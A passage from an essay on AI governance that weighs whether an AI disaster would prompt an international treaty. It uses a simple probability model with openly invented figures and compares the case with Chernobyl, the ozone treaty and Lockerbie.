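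A large AI disaster could still lead to a treaty, even though the incidents of 2026 have not. Three Mile Island led to no worldwide convention either, but it prompted some of the preparation that negotiators used after Chernobyl. Governments could use the 2026 incidents to prepare in the same way, by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident and who must report it.

### What each view implies for action

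A simple calculation helps to compare waiting with preparing. Let d be the chance that a suitable disaster happens in time. Let a be the chance of a binding agreement if it does, and n the chance if it does not. The total chance of an agreement is

da + (1 − d)n

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 30 per cent, and the chance of an international agreement is 50 per cent if one happens and 10 per cent if none does. The total chance of an agreement is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 per cent. If nobody prepares, and this cuts the chance of an agreement to 10 per cent with a disaster and 2 per cent without one, the total falls to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 4 per cent.

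"Suitable" and "in time" are demanding conditions. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of a serious AI disaster that humanity survives and, if one happens, an 80 per cent chance that it comes early enough, then a 70 per cent chance that people trace it to AI, and then a 75 per cent chance that they see it as a reason for restraint. Multiplying these gives about 29 per cent, so someone can consider a disaster likely and still put d at only 0.3.

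The first example assumes that both a disaster and preparation are needed. The other views imply different values for a and n. All the figures below are invented, and d is 0.3 throughout.

| View | a and n with preparation | a and n without preparation | Total with preparation | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters only set the date | 40% and 30% | 6% and 4% | 33% | 5% |
| Disasters change what states will accept | 50% and 6% | 40% and 4% | 19% | 15% |
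| Both are needed | 50% and 10% | 10% and 2% | 22% | 4% |

If disasters only set the date, there is little reason to wait for one. Governments should draft a text and use another occasion, such as the deadline Guterres proposed. If disasters change what states will accept whether or not anyone has prepared, a draft matters less than making sure investigators can establish what happened, for example by requiring companies to keep records of what their AI agents do. If an agreement needs both a disaster and preparation, the priority is to finish preparing before the disaster.

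Preparation for an agreement should probably begin with the disputes that could block it. Among proposals made after past disasters, a dispute that predated the disaster predicted failure better than the lack of a draft did. Another draft treaty would do little to change the American position or to reassure China about inspections. It might help more to develop a way for a country to prove that it is obeying a limit without revealing its models' weights, even if no disaster comes.

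Several conclusions do not depend on the exact figures. Preparation cannot lower the total unless it lowers a or n. A disaster can contribute at most d to the total, so if d is 0.3, it contributes no more than 30 percentage points, even if an agreement would be certain to follow. Whenever d is below one half, raising n by one point increases the total more than raising a by one point. When d is 0.3, the increase is more than twice as large, though n may be harder to raise.

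Other conclusions depend on which view is right, including whether a disaster would do more than preparation to bring about an agreement. If both disaster and preparation are needed, a disaster that was sure to happen would give only a 10 per cent chance of agreement without preparation, compared with 22 per cent from preparing. If disasters change what states will accept regardless of preparation, the same disaster without preparation would give a 40 per cent chance, compared with 19 per cent from preparing.

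A disaster that speeds up rivalry could make an agreement less likely, so that a is smaller than n. If a were 0.05 and n stayed at 0.1, the total chance of an agreement would be 8.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the disaster never happened. Preparation could also backfire by giving governments a reason to refuse a treaty. Before Chernobyl, some governments rejected a convention because they were content with guidelines, and the Paris Call could have the same effect.

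The formula leaves out the people a disaster would harm. It also treats every agreement as equally good, although states acting in a hurry might omit the provisions that would make an agreement effective.

### Where the comparison with past treaties fails

Chernobyl was an example of the harm the conventions addressed. An AI warning shot would demonstrate the feared harm less directly, because the feared system would not exist yet and governments would have to reason from a limited accident to a much worse one. The ozone treaty is a closer parallel in this respect, since negotiators acted on forecasts of damage. But their forecasts came from measured emissions and known chemical reactions, and nobody has an equally good model of how an AI system's abilities will develop.

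Investigators may also learn less from an AI disaster than they did from Chernobyl, which Soviet scientists explained within four months. *Will there be warning shots?* compares an AI disaster with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could find the probable causes and redesign it. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. A treaty that follows an unexplained accident may prohibit the wrong thing.

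Another difference is that states were able to strengthen the ozone treaty several times, and a few years' delay made the ozone layer's recovery longer. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, an agreement that came too late would be useless, and there would be no later disaster to prompt another. The argument that triggers are like streetcars assumes that people will survive to act on the next one. Even a treaty negotiated quickly might take effect too late, since the convention on marking explosives entered into force more than nine years after the Lockerbie bombing.

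Some differences make an agreement on AI easier. The Brussels Times reports that several leading figures, including executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, have called for slower development, although the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs partly because an international agreement would bind its competitors too, and some AI companies may reason the same way.

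An agreement would also need fewer governments at first, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI. If each state has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to sign, as in the earlier example, two states would both be willing 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent for five. Other countries would have to join as they caught up, because companies could otherwise move their work there.
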